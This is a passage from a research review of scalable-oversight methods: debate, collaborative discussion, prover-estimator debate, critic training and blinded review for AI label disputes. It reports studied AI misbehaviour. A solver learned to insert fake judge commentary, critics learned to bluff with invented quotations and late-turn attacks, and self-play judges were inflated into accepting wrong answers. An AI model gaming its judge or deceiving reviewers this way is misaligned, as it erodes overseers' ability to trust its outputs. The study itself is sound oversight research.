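Debaters with assigned sides have to keep arguing even after they realise they are wrong. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a method without this requirement. Two models that disagree look for the crux, the premise or step on which their answers depend. After each exchange, each model can keep its answer or adopt the other's. After up to five turns, a weaker judge reads the discussion and answers the question.

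The researchers tested this on 620 difficult questions on which two strong models had disagreed and one of them was right. Weak judges averaged 62.1% accuracy after these discussions. After a standard debate, in which both models had to keep their original answers, they averaged 49.2%, no better than guessing between the two answers.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| **Judge alone** | 19.6% |
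| **Debate with fixed positions** | 49.2% |
| **Two advisers with no interaction** | 57.0% |
| **Discussion with concessions** | 62.1% |
| **Better adviser alone** | 64.6% |

The gain looks less impressive next to the other rows. Showing the judge two independent arguments brought most of the improvement over debate, and the better adviser alone was more accurate than the judge was after any of these methods, though nobody would know in advance which adviser was better on a new task. For GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark, the judges' accuracy was only about 38% after discussion, compared with about 57% after reading two independent arguments.

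The judge also stopped acting as a check. When the two models agreed, which happened in at least 96% of cases, the GPT-4o mini judge adopted their answer 605 times out of 607. Accuracy then depended almost entirely on whether the models had agreed on the right answer, and often they had not. Jiang and colleagues call this an "agreement trap". GPT-4o changed its answer especially often. Half of its recorded decisions went from wrong to right, but more than a third went from right to wrong.

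The method assumes that both models are trying to find the truth. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that it is as vulnerable as debate if a model is dishonest. In a label dispute, a flagging model rewarded when its flags are accepted would have little reason to concede, and a cooperative defender might concede too easily. If the defender accepted a wrong flag, the reviewer would see that both models agreed and probably approve the flag. The method did best with the weakest judges and slightly worse than debate with stronger ones, so the reviewers it helps most are also poorly placed to notice when the models agree on a wrong flag.

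### Flaws that neither side can find

All of these methods work better when someone can find the mistake. But when Barnes and Christiano tested debates about physics questions with human debaters, in *Debate update*, they found that a dishonest debater could often build what they call an obfuscated argument, which has a fatal flaw that is very hard to locate.

A simple example is a number that is the product of two huge primes. A quick test shows that the number has factors but doesn't reveal what they are, and finding them can take far more computing power than either debater has. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime because it has no factors below some chosen value and none above it. The opponent knows that one of those claims must be false but can't tell which, and splitting the ranges further doesn't help. The approach from the earlier example of counting primes fails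 here because it relied on the opponent always knowing which half was wrong.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this exact example would defeat a debate, because the honest side could explain why factors are hard to find. Less obvious arguments are the bigger problem. In their method for building one, the debater starts with an answer to defend and picks a related sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater argues that the sub-claim is true and supports the answer, then repeats the process many times. The resulting argument can contain false steps that even the debater can't identify.

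Suppose a justification for a flag has 100 steps and one is wrong. A reviewer who checks five at random has a 5% chance of finding it. The label's defender can say only that there must be a flaw somewhere. A dishonest defender could make the same complaint about a correct justification of the same length. Accepting such complaints lowers *t*, and ignoring them raises *f*.

### Asking the opponent for probabilities

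*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version of debate in which the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, estimates how likely each is to be true and how the truth of one is connected to the truth of the others. The prover then disputes one estimate as too high or too low and breaks that smaller claim down further. At the end, a human judges a claim small enough to check directly. The prover earns points for identifying the direction of an error, and more points for a larger error.

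Suppose a justification has ten steps, exactly one is false, and neither model can identify it. The estimator can give each step a 90% chance of being true and still point out that one must be false, so the conclusion doesn't follow. If the prover disputes one of the estimates as too low, it has a 90% chance of gaining 10 points and a 10% chance of losing 90, so its average gain is zero. If all ten steps are true and the prover can show it, the same challenge gains 10 points every time. This example leaves out the later rounds, but it shows how the scoring can separate an honest argument from an obfuscated one.

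An honest prover's guarantee of a positive reward rests on two assumptions. The first is that the prover can answer every smaller question that might come up. The second is stability, meaning that small doubts about the individual steps don't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each step's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, a ρ-stable argument satisfies

$$P(\text{the conclusion changes}) \leq \rho\,\varepsilon$$

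An argument with a lower ρ is more robust. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works. A quarter of those would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of overturning the majority is at most 4%. A chain of 100 steps that all have to be true has a ρ of 100, so if each step has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion's chance of failing could be as high as 100%.

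Unstable arguments also make the honest prover's guaranteed reward very small. The theorem guarantees at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where *d* is the number of levels at which the prover breaks claims down. With three levels, this minimum is 1/256 when ρ is 4 and 1/100,000,000 when ρ is 100. The estimator needs much more computing power to keep a dishonest prover's reward below such small minimums. The computing power it needs also rises exponentially with the number of smaller claims at each level, so the prover has to use only a few at a time.

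Protection against wrong arguments does not require stability. By the theorem, for any given prover, there is an estimator that can keep the prover's average reward from wrong answers close to zero, even if the prover uses obfuscated arguments. However, a true claim can lose if every available argument for it is unstable. In a label dispute where the flagging model is the prover, *f* would stay low, but some correct flags would fail because their justifications were too unstable.

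The original main theorem defined stability incorrectly. Three of the co-authors found and fixed the error, and the version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in July 2026 measures changes in each step's overall probability instead of its probability given the other steps. The result is still theoretical. It proves that a good enough estimator exists, but not that developers would find one by training the two models against each other.

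Brown-Cohen and colleagues use code review to show what a stable argument might look like. A reviewer who suspects that a program has a bug, but can't find it, can ask for enough tests that the verdict doesn't depend on any single one. When a program is flagged as broken, the equivalent would be several independent failing inputs that the reviewer can run. Even if the label's defender disputed one or two of them, the rest would still be evidence against the label.

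## What happens when the arguing models are trained against each other?

Most of the opponents described so far were ordinary models instructed to argue. Training rewards both models for whatever wins, so a counter-argument that helps the judge at first may later stop helping.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) had two copies of a small Llama model argue for assigned answers to questions about stories the judge couldn't read. They rewarded each copy according to the judge's confidence in its side. Training made the judge's verdicts 4 percentage points more accurate, an early encouraging result. When they trained a lone consultant in the same way, the judge sided with it about half the time, up from 36%, but became no more accurate.

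The trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before. The trained consultant mostly repeated itself, and 98% of the quotations in its second speech had already appeared in its first. Its methods also depended more on the judge. The correlation between win rates with two different judges was 0.98 for the debaters but only 0.51 for the consultants. Direct replies seem to have added little to the judge's accuracy, which was 77% after a debate and 75% after reading two consultants who had never seen each other's arguments.

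### A critic rewarded for the judge's verdict

Google DeepMind's experiments in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* are a closer match for a label dispute, which starts with an answer already in place. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts provide the reward. A solver writes a solution to a competition maths problem, and a critic critiques it. A judge model reads both and votes eight times on whether the solver's final answer is correct. The solver earns the share of votes in its favour, *r*, and the critic earns 1 − *r*, so a 6–2 vote for the solver gives the solver 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

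The critic is in much the same position as a model rewarded for accepted flags. It argues that an existing answer is wrong and is rewarded if the judge agrees, whether or not the judge is right. A win against a correct solution is equivalent to a wrongful win. But unlike a flagging model, which can stay silent, the critic must respond to every solution. The solver also learns from the critic's attacks, which a label can't do.

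The arithmetic of the flagging reward applies to the critic too. If a share *q* of the solutions is right, and *t* and *f* are the judge's acceptance rates for solutions, the critic's average reward is

$$1 - [\,qt + (1-q)f\,]$$

If 75 out of 100 solutions are right, for example, lowering *t* by one point gains the critic three times as much as lowering *f* by one point.

| Critique | *t* | *f* | *t* − *f* | Critic's total reward |
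|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Has no effect** | 90% | 50% | 40 points | 20 |
| **Exposes real errors** | 90% | 20% | 70 points | 27.5 |
| **Casts doubt on right solutions** | 70% | 50% | 20 points | 35 |

The critic that casts doubt on correct solutions gets the most reward and leaves the judge least able to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Whether this happens in practice depends on how hard it is to persuade the judge to reject a correct solution.

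### Training with and without a critic

In the DeepMind experiments, one model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family played both solver and critic, and learned from both roles. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed the same throughout. It could solve about 67% of the test problems itself. The solver started slightly below that rate and soon exceeded it. The team used the true answers only to measure progress, except in one comparison run.

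They tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. If *A* is the share of all solutions that the judge accepts, then in terms of *t* and *f* it is

$$\mathrm{MCC} = (t-f)\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{A(1-A)}}$$

MCC is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that guesses. It equals *t* − *f* when the share of solutions the judge accepts is the same as the share that are correct.

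Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell. The solver's accuracy improved at first and then declined. With a critic, MCC held steady for much longer and accuracy stayed close to its peak.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge alone** | 72.6% | Falls |
| **Judge with a critic** | 74.7% | Holds |
| **True answers** | 77.3% | Levels off |

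Adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with true answers. The gain was only two points, based on four runs with a critic and three without. The team estimates a more than 99% chance that peak performance is really higher with the critic, but acknowledges that this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

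Keeping accuracy steady after its peak matters more, because developers who lack true answers can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so don't know when to stop training. This includes developers using a model to correct labels, since the true labels are what they are trying to find.

With no critic to contradict it, the solver began adding fake commentary to its solutions, written as if by the judge or the absent critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such commentary by the time training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. In one example, the solver miscounted the possible orders in which a secretary could type some letters, then added remarks that the critic could find no flaws and the logic was sound. The judge accepted the answer. During training, the judge's written assessments also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

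Persuasion carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. When the solver trained on true answers, its reward was much higher on the training problems than on new ones. The gap was far smaller when the reward came from the judge. The team suggests that the judge makes similar mistakes on many kinds of problems, whereas a mathematical technique may work only on a few. If reviewers also repeat their mistakes across problems, wording that wins one label dispute will help win many others.

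### Rebuttals before a weaker judge

The team then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems alone. This weaker judge did worst with no critic, better with a critic, and best when the solver could also reply to the critique. With that rebuttal, the solver became almost as accurate as it had been with the stronger judge and a critic. The rebuttal made no difference with the stronger judge.

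In one of these debates, the critic urged the judge to check a calculus step carefully but didn't name any error in it. The step was correct, and the judge accepted the solution after the solver explained the step in its rebuttal. Elasky and colleagues found that one critique provided almost all the benefit of a debate, but nobody had trained their critics to win. A rebuttal may be more useful when the critic has learned to cast doubt on correct steps.

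### What the critics learned to do

The critic's original instructions told it to be an "honest broker" and to confirm that a solution was right if it found no important flaw. It often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely conceded anything. Critics trained with instructions to give the strongest evidence against the solution ended up behaving the same way. Instructions to be truthful failed in a similar way when El and Zou trained models to win over customers and voters.

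Some of the trained critic's objections were good. In one problem, the solver calculated the smallest value of an expression by assuming that a related quantity could reach its lower limit. The critic pointed out that it couldn't, and the judge rightly rejected the answer. The critic also caught steps the solver had skipped. But it often complained about wording, such as whether the problem meant real or complex numbers. These complaints won a few of the judge's votes but seldom a majority.

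When arguing to the weakened judge, the critic mainly bluffed. It invented quotations from the solution and wrongly accused the solver of misreading the problem, and it often succeeded. The solver's rebuttals also became more aggressive, with bold type, capital letters and accusations against the critic. The judge's verdicts improved even though both sides' arguments got worse.

### Why the critic needed a word limit

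In preliminary runs, the critic had no length limit. Its critiques grew much longer, it won on almost every problem, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. The team attributes this to the judge's bias toward long answers. They consider it the default outcome of training with current models unless something restrains the players.

A critic that always wins ruins the training because the solver can learn only from differences in its reward. If the critic brings the average reward for both right and wrong solutions close to zero, the solver gains almost nothing by being right.

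The team limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs and penalised the critic in proportion to any excess. The critic's private reasoning had no length limit. All three limits kept training stable and led to similar accuracy, although at 150 words the critic used more bold type and sometimes dominated.

The drawback of the 150-word limit is that some real errors take longer to explain. In a post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the team acknowledges that the limit may suppress substantive critiques and let subtle mistakes through. A word limit on justifications would have the same drawback for correct flags on complicated examples. The 150-word limit also blocks only one way of exploiting the judge, since the critics still used capital letters and announced catastrophic flaws within it.

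### Knowing the answer and convincing the judge

Perhaps the critic bluffed because it couldn't tell which solutions were wrong. To test what it could do, the DeepMind team froze the solver and trained only the critic, this time using the true answers. In one run, they rewarded the critic for classifying solutions correctly. In another, they rewarded it when the judge reached the correct verdict after reading its critique.

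The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well, including on new problems, but made only slow progress at getting the judge to the correct verdict. The two rewards measure different tasks, so their learning curves are only roughly comparable, but the critic's difficulty was evidently not just in telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. The team suggests that the judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or too unlikely to change its initial verdict.

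This is discouraging for label disputes. A model may correctly identify a wrong label and still fail to convince a weaker reviewer, even after being rewarded only for correct verdicts. The same kind of model bluffed without any such training. The problem may be worse in maths than in programming, because a judge who spots a flaw in a solution still has to work out whether the final answer is wrong, while a failing test for a program is easier to act on.

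### A better solver and a less reliable judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* contrasts its results with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, who also trained a solver and a critic on maths problems with a weaker judge. Their solver became more accurate too, but their critic learned to win with spurious objections, and the judge became less reliable as training went on. In longer exchanges, the critic sometimes agreed with the solution at first and attacked it only in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

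A solver can improve while its judge gets worse, because the solver only needs right solutions to win more often than wrong ones. In an invented example, a critic cuts the judge's acceptance rate for right solutions (*t*) from 90% to 30% and for wrong solutions (*f*) from 50% to 5%. The judge now rejects most right solutions, but being right still raises the solver's chance of acceptance by 25 points, so training still rewards improvement. In a label dispute, a reviewer this easily swayed would overturn 70% of the correct labels that the model attacked.

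Wells and colleagues used easier problems than the DeepMind team, and their model could mostly solve and check them before any training. The DeepMind team thinks this is why Wells and colleagues limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, to leave it room to improve. The DeepMind model was more capable and could reason at length in private. Its critics also had strict word limits, and before the team introduced them, the critics overwhelmed the judge too. The limits therefore plausibly explain much of the difference in results, but no experiment has changed the features of the set-ups one at a time.

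### Does the critic need to be trained?

Training two models together is expensive, so in 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment approximated it by selecting among drafts. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, at a cost of about $500. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged the results. The researchers then calculated which solutions would win if the solver, the critic or both picked the best of several drafts, for 28 questions involving programs, visual puzzles and formal proofs.

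Without a critic, picking the solutions the judge liked best made the programs less accurate but raised accuracy on the puzzles by about 20 points. Adding an ordinary critique prevented the drop in accuracy on the programs. Picking the most damaging of ten critiques made almost no further difference on any task. Rebuttals helped with programs and puzzles but made the proofs less accurate.

In a follow-up, the researchers found that averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques helped a lot. Searching the same number of critiques for the most damaging one added little beyond that, except on programs with rebuttals. In a label dispute, a few independent opinions from an untrained critic might therefore be more useful than one opinion from a critic trained to win.

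The averages hide some variation. Stronger critics did help on five of the ten programming questions, usually because they worked out an input on which the program failed. One program used a faulty formula for the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network. For a star with two points joined to a centre, the formula gives 6. A weak critic also calculated 6, concluded that the formula was right by accident, and left the judge 59% confident in the program. A strong critic calculated 4, called the formula wrong, and reduced the judge's confidence to zero.

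The true value is 5, because it takes one move to reach the first point and an average of four more to reach the other. The judge was right that the formula was wrong, but the number that convinced the judge was also wrong. The judge had accepted a specific, confident calculation without checking it, and a similar error could have led the judge to reject a correct program.

Arcadia Alignment's conclusion about training the critic conflicts with the DeepMind team's. In DeepMind's preliminary runs, a frozen critic did no better than having no critic, and the team concluded that the critic has to train alongside the solver. The conclusions may differ because a solver in training can gradually learn to get past a fixed critic on every question, whereas Arcadia's solver could only choose among solutions it had already written. Arcadia also turned off the debaters' private reasoning and had too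 few questions to detect small gains from a stronger critic.

### Training a prover and an estimator

Prover-estimator debate is supposed to protect the judge from arguments whose flaws nobody can find, but its guarantees assume that both models play well. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models to play it, using small Llama models, mostly with one billion parameters, and multiple-choice questions about long passages. Each debate started with the claim that an answer was correct, which was broken into smaller claims, and ended with a stronger model's ruling on the last of these.

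The estimator was trained to minimise its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the truth. If a claim is true, an estimate of 80% scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, and an estimate of 50% scores 0.25. The estimator's score fluctuated throughout training without clearly improving. The prover's behaviour barely changed, and its average reward stayed around or below zero. Versions with three and eight billion parameters had the same problems. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter version, the smaller claims had little to do with the original one, and the estimator gave nearly everything a probability close to 50%.

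Guan and Hou argue that the problem is structural, because good incentives at the end of a game don't guarantee that models can learn to reach that point. They also say that their results don't refute the theory. They list small models, shallow debates and unreliable verdicts on the final claims as limitations, any of which could have prevented learning. The models never became good enough to build a well-hidden flaw, so the experiment didn't test the protection that prover-estimator debate offers. It does show that developers can't yet use the method for label disputes without further work.

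### Two persuaders

Models trained against each other are still rewarded for persuading the judge. When their rewards are *r* and 1 − *r*, the total is always 1, and each model's share depends entirely on the judge's verdict. An opponent changes how much a model can gain from persuasion without substance. When the DeepMind solver had a critic, it stopped writing fake commentary, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. In the basic version, no model answered the critic, and its bad behavior continued.

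The DeepMind team can tolerate a critic that lies because they keep only the solver's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. In the post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, they compare the critic to a motivated defence attorney and say that it may lie, as long as the solver ends up correct and well-behaved. This view fits another of their experiments, in which they told both players to mislead a weakened judge. The critic kept inventing errors throughout training and the judge's verdicts got worse, but the solver still learned to solve the problems about as accurately as before.

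Developers keep the verdict of a label dispute, so every successful bluff by a flagging model trained like the critic would put a wrong label into the data, and the label it attacked could not improve in response. Training the flagging model in the solver's role looks safer. It would propose a corrected label and justify it, while a second model, the defender, argued for the original label and was rewarded for getting flags rejected. The DeepMind results suggest that flags from a model trained this way might stay accurate for longer than flags from a model trained on acceptance alone. But the defender would learn to attack right flags as well as wrong ones, so it could keep many wrong labels in place. Developers could use the defender only during training and review the flags without it afterwards, but the reviewer would then face a trained persuader with no model arguing the other side.

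## Does it help if the reviewer judges before reading the argument?

Developers can also limit persuasion by controlling what the reviewer sees and when. They have three main ways to do this.

In a blinded review, a fresh reviewer answers the question without seeing the label, the flag or the justification. A program then accepts the flag if the reviewer's answer matches the model's. In a commit-first review, the reviewer records an answer before using the justification. In an anonymous comparison, the reviewer reads a case for the existing label and a case for the model's proposed answer without knowing which is which.

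| Design | What it blocks | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| **Blinded review** | Persuasion and deference to the label | The reviewer's own mistakes |
| **Commit-first review** | Most influence on the first answer | Persuasion, if the reviewer may change the answer |
| **Anonymous comparison** | Deference to the label or the model | Persuasive content and style |

In the dispute over the second-largest value in 5, 5, 3, a blinded reviewer would grade the program without a justification to distract them, so they might notice the line about repeated values. But if that line weren't there and the flag were right, they might never think to try a list with repeats. A commit-first reviewer would still get the idea from the justification, after forming their own view.

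### A judge that learns nothing from a wrong answer

The strongest evidence for judging before reading the argument comes from school mathematics. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had the small model Qwen3-4B answer word problems from the GSM8K benchmark and judge its own answers without a reference solution. Zhou then trained the model to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected, a process called self-play. Zhou used the true answers only to measure the results.

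After self-play, the judge accepted 94% of answers, up from 72%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. The judge had accepted about 96% of right answers from the start, so almost all of the increase came from wrong ones. The false acceptance rate, *f*, rose from 65% to 91%, and discrimination fell from 31 points to 6. The wrong answers the judge accepted after training were shorter on average than before, with a clean structure and bad arithmetic, so padding doesn't explain why the judge accepted them.

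Rewarding the model for winning the judge's approval seems to have been the cause. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the judge did not become more generous, and accuracy rose by about three points.

Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without reasoning first. When the models could reason, they started at 76% to 88% accuracy, and the judge's acceptance rate exceeded their true accuracy by only 9 to 13 points. That gap can't be larger than the share of answers that are wrong. Even so, in one of these settings the judge accepted 54% of the answers that were still wrong after self-play.

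### Why a panel of judges didn't help

Judges from other model families, and a larger Qwen model, also accepted most of the wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B accepted 57%, Gemma-3-12B 92% and Qwen3-14B 77%. Zhou then formed a panel of the original Qwen judge, Llama and Gemma that accepted an answer only if all three models did. The panel still accepted 55% of the wrong answers in one run and 65% on average over three runs.

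If the three judges had made their mistakes independently, the panel in the first run would have accepted

$$0.906 \times 0.568 \times 0.918 \approx 47\%$$

of the wrong answers. The real figure was higher because the judges tended to accept the same ones. Zhou proves that this problem doesn't depend on the voting rule. If every judge is more likely to accept an answer the more plausible it looks, and an extra vote in favour can never hurt an answer, then the panel will accept a wrong answer that looks plausible enough to all of them.

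Using the panel's verdict as the training reward raised the panel's false acceptance rate from 41% to 73%, and that of a Qwen3-14B judge outside the panel from 56% to 85%. For label disputes, this suggests that adding reviewers who read the same justification may offer little protection.

### Writing down an answer first

Zhou next told the judge to solve each problem itself and to reject the model's answer if unsure. The judge still accepted 72% of wrong answers. Zhou then made it write "My answer:" followed by its own answer before comparing the two. The judge could see the model's answer throughout, but could accept it only if the two matched.

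| How the judge decides | Wrong answers accepted (*f*) |
|---|---|
| **Scores the answer** | 90.6% |
| **Told to solve the problem, then scores** | 71.9% |
| **Writes its own answer first** | 1.2% |
| **Solves the problem without seeing the answer** | 1.0% |

The two middle figures come from 128 questions and the others from the full test of 1,319. The blinded judge accepted 97% of right answers, so it wasn't just rejecting everything. Llama improved in the same way, and its *f* fell to 3.5% when it committed first.

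Zhou concludes that seeing the model's answer anchored the judge, pulling its own view towards that answer. Some of the gain may also come from having room to think. The scoring judge had to fit its scores and a brief explanation into 256 tokens, which left little space to work through a problem. In a later experiment, Zhou gave the blinded solver 2,048 tokens and turned its reasoning on.

Blind solving also worked as a training reward. When Zhou repeated the self-play with this reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. The new reward stopped the model from learning to fool the judge, but the model's accuracy at mathematics stayed roughly flat.

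The results were similar when Gemma-3-12B was the model in training. When the reward was its own approval, its acceptance rate became inflated in three of five runs. When a blinded Qwen3-4B solver provided the reward, the rate did not become inflated in any of three runs. However, one of the three corresponding runs with the ordinary reward also showed no inflation, so only two of the three pairs show a clear difference.

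These judges had a big advantage over a typical reviewer of flags. Qwen3-4B could solve 93% of the problems on its own, while the model it was judging answered about 20% correctly. In a label dispute, the reviewer is often weaker than the model it is reviewing.

A programming test in the same paper comes closer to that situation. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems, and a judge chose among them. When Qwen3-8B judged, its approval rate for the chosen programs was 38 percentage points higher than their true pass rate. The gap fell to 23 points when it sketched its own solution first. When Qwen3-1.7B judged its own programs, sketching a solution first increased the gap from 59 points to 64, because most of its own solutions were wrong.

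### The limit on a blinded reviewer's mistakes

Zhou also derived a limit on how many wrong answers an independent reviewer can accept. Consider only the items on which the model's answer is wrong, and let *s* be the share of these that the reviewer answers correctly. A blinded reviewer can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, and a reviewer who makes the same mistake is certainly wrong. Therefore

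$$f = P(\text{same wrong answer}) \leq P(\text{reviewer is wrong}) = 1 - s$$

On GSM8K, *s* was about 93%, so *f* could be at most 7%. The measured rate was much lower because two solvers who both get a word problem wrong usually arrive at different numbers.

Developers can use the bound to check whether a reviewer decides independently. The judge that Zhou told to solve each problem itself accepted 72% of wrong answers, about ten times the bound, so it can't have been solving the problems independently and accepting only matching answers.

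The accuracy in the formula must be measured on items that the model gets wrong. A reviewer who answers 90% of all questions correctly might get only 60% of these right, because questions that are hard for the model tend to be hard for the reviewer too. The limit on *f* would then be 40% instead of 10%. A reviewer trained on similar data to the model may also make the same mistakes.

### When there are only two possible answers

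A two-way label, such as correct or incorrect, removes the benefit of the reviewer and the model making different mistakes. There is only one wrong answer, so they always agree when both are wrong, and *f* equals 1 − *s*.

Suppose a blinded reviewer is right 60% of the time, whether the flag is right or wrong. This reviewer accepts 60% of right flags (*t*) and 40% of wrong ones (*f*). Suppose another reviewer reads the justifications and accepts 85% of right flags and 60% of wrong ones. If half of the flags are right, 60% of the flags the blinded reviewer accepts are right, compared with 59% for the other reviewer. The net gain in correct labels from 100 flags depends on how many of them are right.

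| | Blinded reviewer | Reviewer who reads the argument | Accept every flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| **30 of 100 flags right** | −10 | −16.5 | −40 |
| **50 of 100 flags right** | +10 | +12.5 | 0 |
| **80 of 100 flags right** | +40 | +56 | +60 |

With these rates, blinding is better when fewer than about 44% of the flags are right. Above that, the reviewer who reads the argument does better despite accepting more wrong flags, because blinding removes the model's extra knowledge along with its persuasion. When 80% of the flags are right, both reviewers do worse than they would by accepting every flag, since they reject more right flags than wrong ones.

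Adding blinded reviewers can help if they make different mistakes. If three reviewers were each right 60% of the time and their errors were independent, their majority verdict would be right about 65% of the time. The gain would be smaller if they found the same questions difficult.

### Why judges of images gained less

In the image benchmark JUPE, telling judges to work out their own answer first raised the share of wrong answers they rejected by only about three percentage points. Cai and colleagues report that the 14 judges in their main test averaged 52% accuracy when they answered the questions themselves. Even if the judges had worked independently, the limit on *f* would have been about 48%, and probably higher on the questions that the answering model got wrong.

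Weak solving can't fully explain the errors, because the judges still accepted more than 70% of wrong answers after the instruction. They never wrote down their own answers, and they could still see the persuasive explanation when deciding whether to accept. Zhou's judge had to write its own answer and reject any model answer that didn't match, regardless of the model's reasoning.

The image judges were therefore treated much like Zhou's judge when it was told to solve the problem but didn't have to record an answer. For a closer comparison, they would write their answers first and a program would check for matches. The improvement would probably still be smaller than in school mathematics, because the image judges got so many of the questions wrong.

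### What a blinded reviewer still needs to see

Blinding should not hide the material needed to answer the question. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested judges with and without the source document that an answer was supposed to follow. On 1,100 claims, three judges averaged 57% to 59% accuracy across supported and unsupported claims without the document, and 78% to 80% with it. Using a more expensive judge did not make up for the missing document, even though the most expensive cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

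A judge without the source can also reject a correct answer because it would have answered differently. On a set of questions from the HaluEval benchmark, a judge given the question and answer but not the supporting text flagged 54% of correct answers as wrong. When also given the text, it flagged 15%. When given only the answer, it flagged 20%.

Kumar and colleagues had expected the judge to do worse without the question. They suggest that seeing the question led the judge to form its own belief about the answer and treat that belief as the official solution. They can't be sure, because the wording of the prompts also differed between these conditions. If they are right, a reviewer who judges before reading the argument and has too little information could confidently reject a correct flag, or accept a wrong flag that matches the reviewer's own mistaken belief.

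A reviewer may not need to read all of a long source. In another test, Kumar and colleagues showed a judge only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text. The judge found almost as many errors as with the full source (91% compared with 93%), with slightly more false alarms. A flagging model could also point to a passage without arguing about it. But a model rewarded when its flags are accepted might leave out a passage that supports the label.

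Committing to an answer before reading the argument is also harder when a question has many good answers. Kumar and colleagues asked a judge to find errors in summaries of news articles. The judge wrongly flagged 31% of correct sentences when it had only the article, and 70% when it also had a correct human-written summary, apparently because it treated legitimate differences as errors. A summary that a reviewer wrote in advance could have the same effect. On questions with a single right answer, a reference answer improved the judge's accuracy.

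### Hiding which answer came from the model

An anonymous comparison lets the reviewer use both arguments but removes any reason to favour one because of its source. Source labels can sway judges even when the content is the same. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026), five small open models compared pairs of summaries. One language model had written both summaries in a pair, with the same content in different words, but the researchers labelled one as written by a language model and the other as produced by an older method.

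The judges first saw the labels swapped and then learned the supposedly true ones. They changed their verdicts 76% to 85% of the time, even though the summaries stayed the same. Tapwal and colleagues then had the judges write notes with supporting quotations, locked the notes, and had the judges score the summaries from the notes alone. This reduced the reversals to between 5% and 22%.

Part of this stability probably came from judges with locked notes calling more pairs ties. With no labels visible, they called 82% to 94% of pairs ties, while ordinary judges almost never did. A tie is sensible for two equivalent summaries, but a reviewer of flags usually has to choose. The experiment doesn't show whether locked notes help a judge find the better of two unequal answers, and the rates are reported without confidence intervals.

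Judges can still be influenced by a summary's style when its source is hidden. When the researchers padded one summary with redundant text, the ordinary judges' choices shifted towards it by 4 to 11 percentage points. Giving judges a list of criteria such as accuracy and fluency increased the shift to between 9 and 14 points, while locked notes kept it to 2 points or less.

In the earlier experiments by Kim and Khashabi, neutral side-by-side comparison also made wrong challenges less successful. But an existing label usually has no written defence, so developers would have to produce one. If the same model wrote both cases to the same length, the reviewer would have fewer clues about which answer the model preferred. A model rewarded for winning the dispute could still write a weaker case for the label.

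### Second readers of mammograms

Breast cancer screening offers a large real-world comparison of blinded and unblinded review. In England, two specialists read each woman's mammograms, and some screening centres hide the first reader's decision from the second. In *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021) examined records for 1.12 million women from 43 centres.

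When the first reader wanted to call a woman back for more tests, second readers who couldn't see that decision disagreed with it 38.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% for those who could. When the first reader saw no reason to call her back, blinding made almost no difference to the second reader's decision. So seeing the first reader's decision mainly made second readers more likely to agree that there was a problem. A reviewer of a flagged label is also being asked to agree that there is a problem.

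With blinding, 22.1% of the women called back had cancer, compared with 20.6% without it. Screening found cancer in about the same share of all women either way. These differences may partly reflect how the centres worked, because first readers also called back fewer women where the second reader was blinded, even though they decided first and had no earlier decision to influence them.

Cooper and colleagues also cite a Dutch comparison in which blinded double reading found 83% of cancers and unblinded reading found 76%. Blinded reading led to more biopsies of harmless tissue. The Dutch programme, unlike the English centres, had no procedure for settling disagreements between the two readers.

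An independent second opinion catches more real cases but also adds false alarms. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, a study of 99,013 mammograms, the second reader called back another 612 women. Of these, 82 (about 13%) had cancer, compared with 21% of the women called back by the first reader. Both readers in these programmes were trained specialists, so the results provide little evidence about a blinded reviewer who knows much less than the model.

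### Examining the evidence before the suspect

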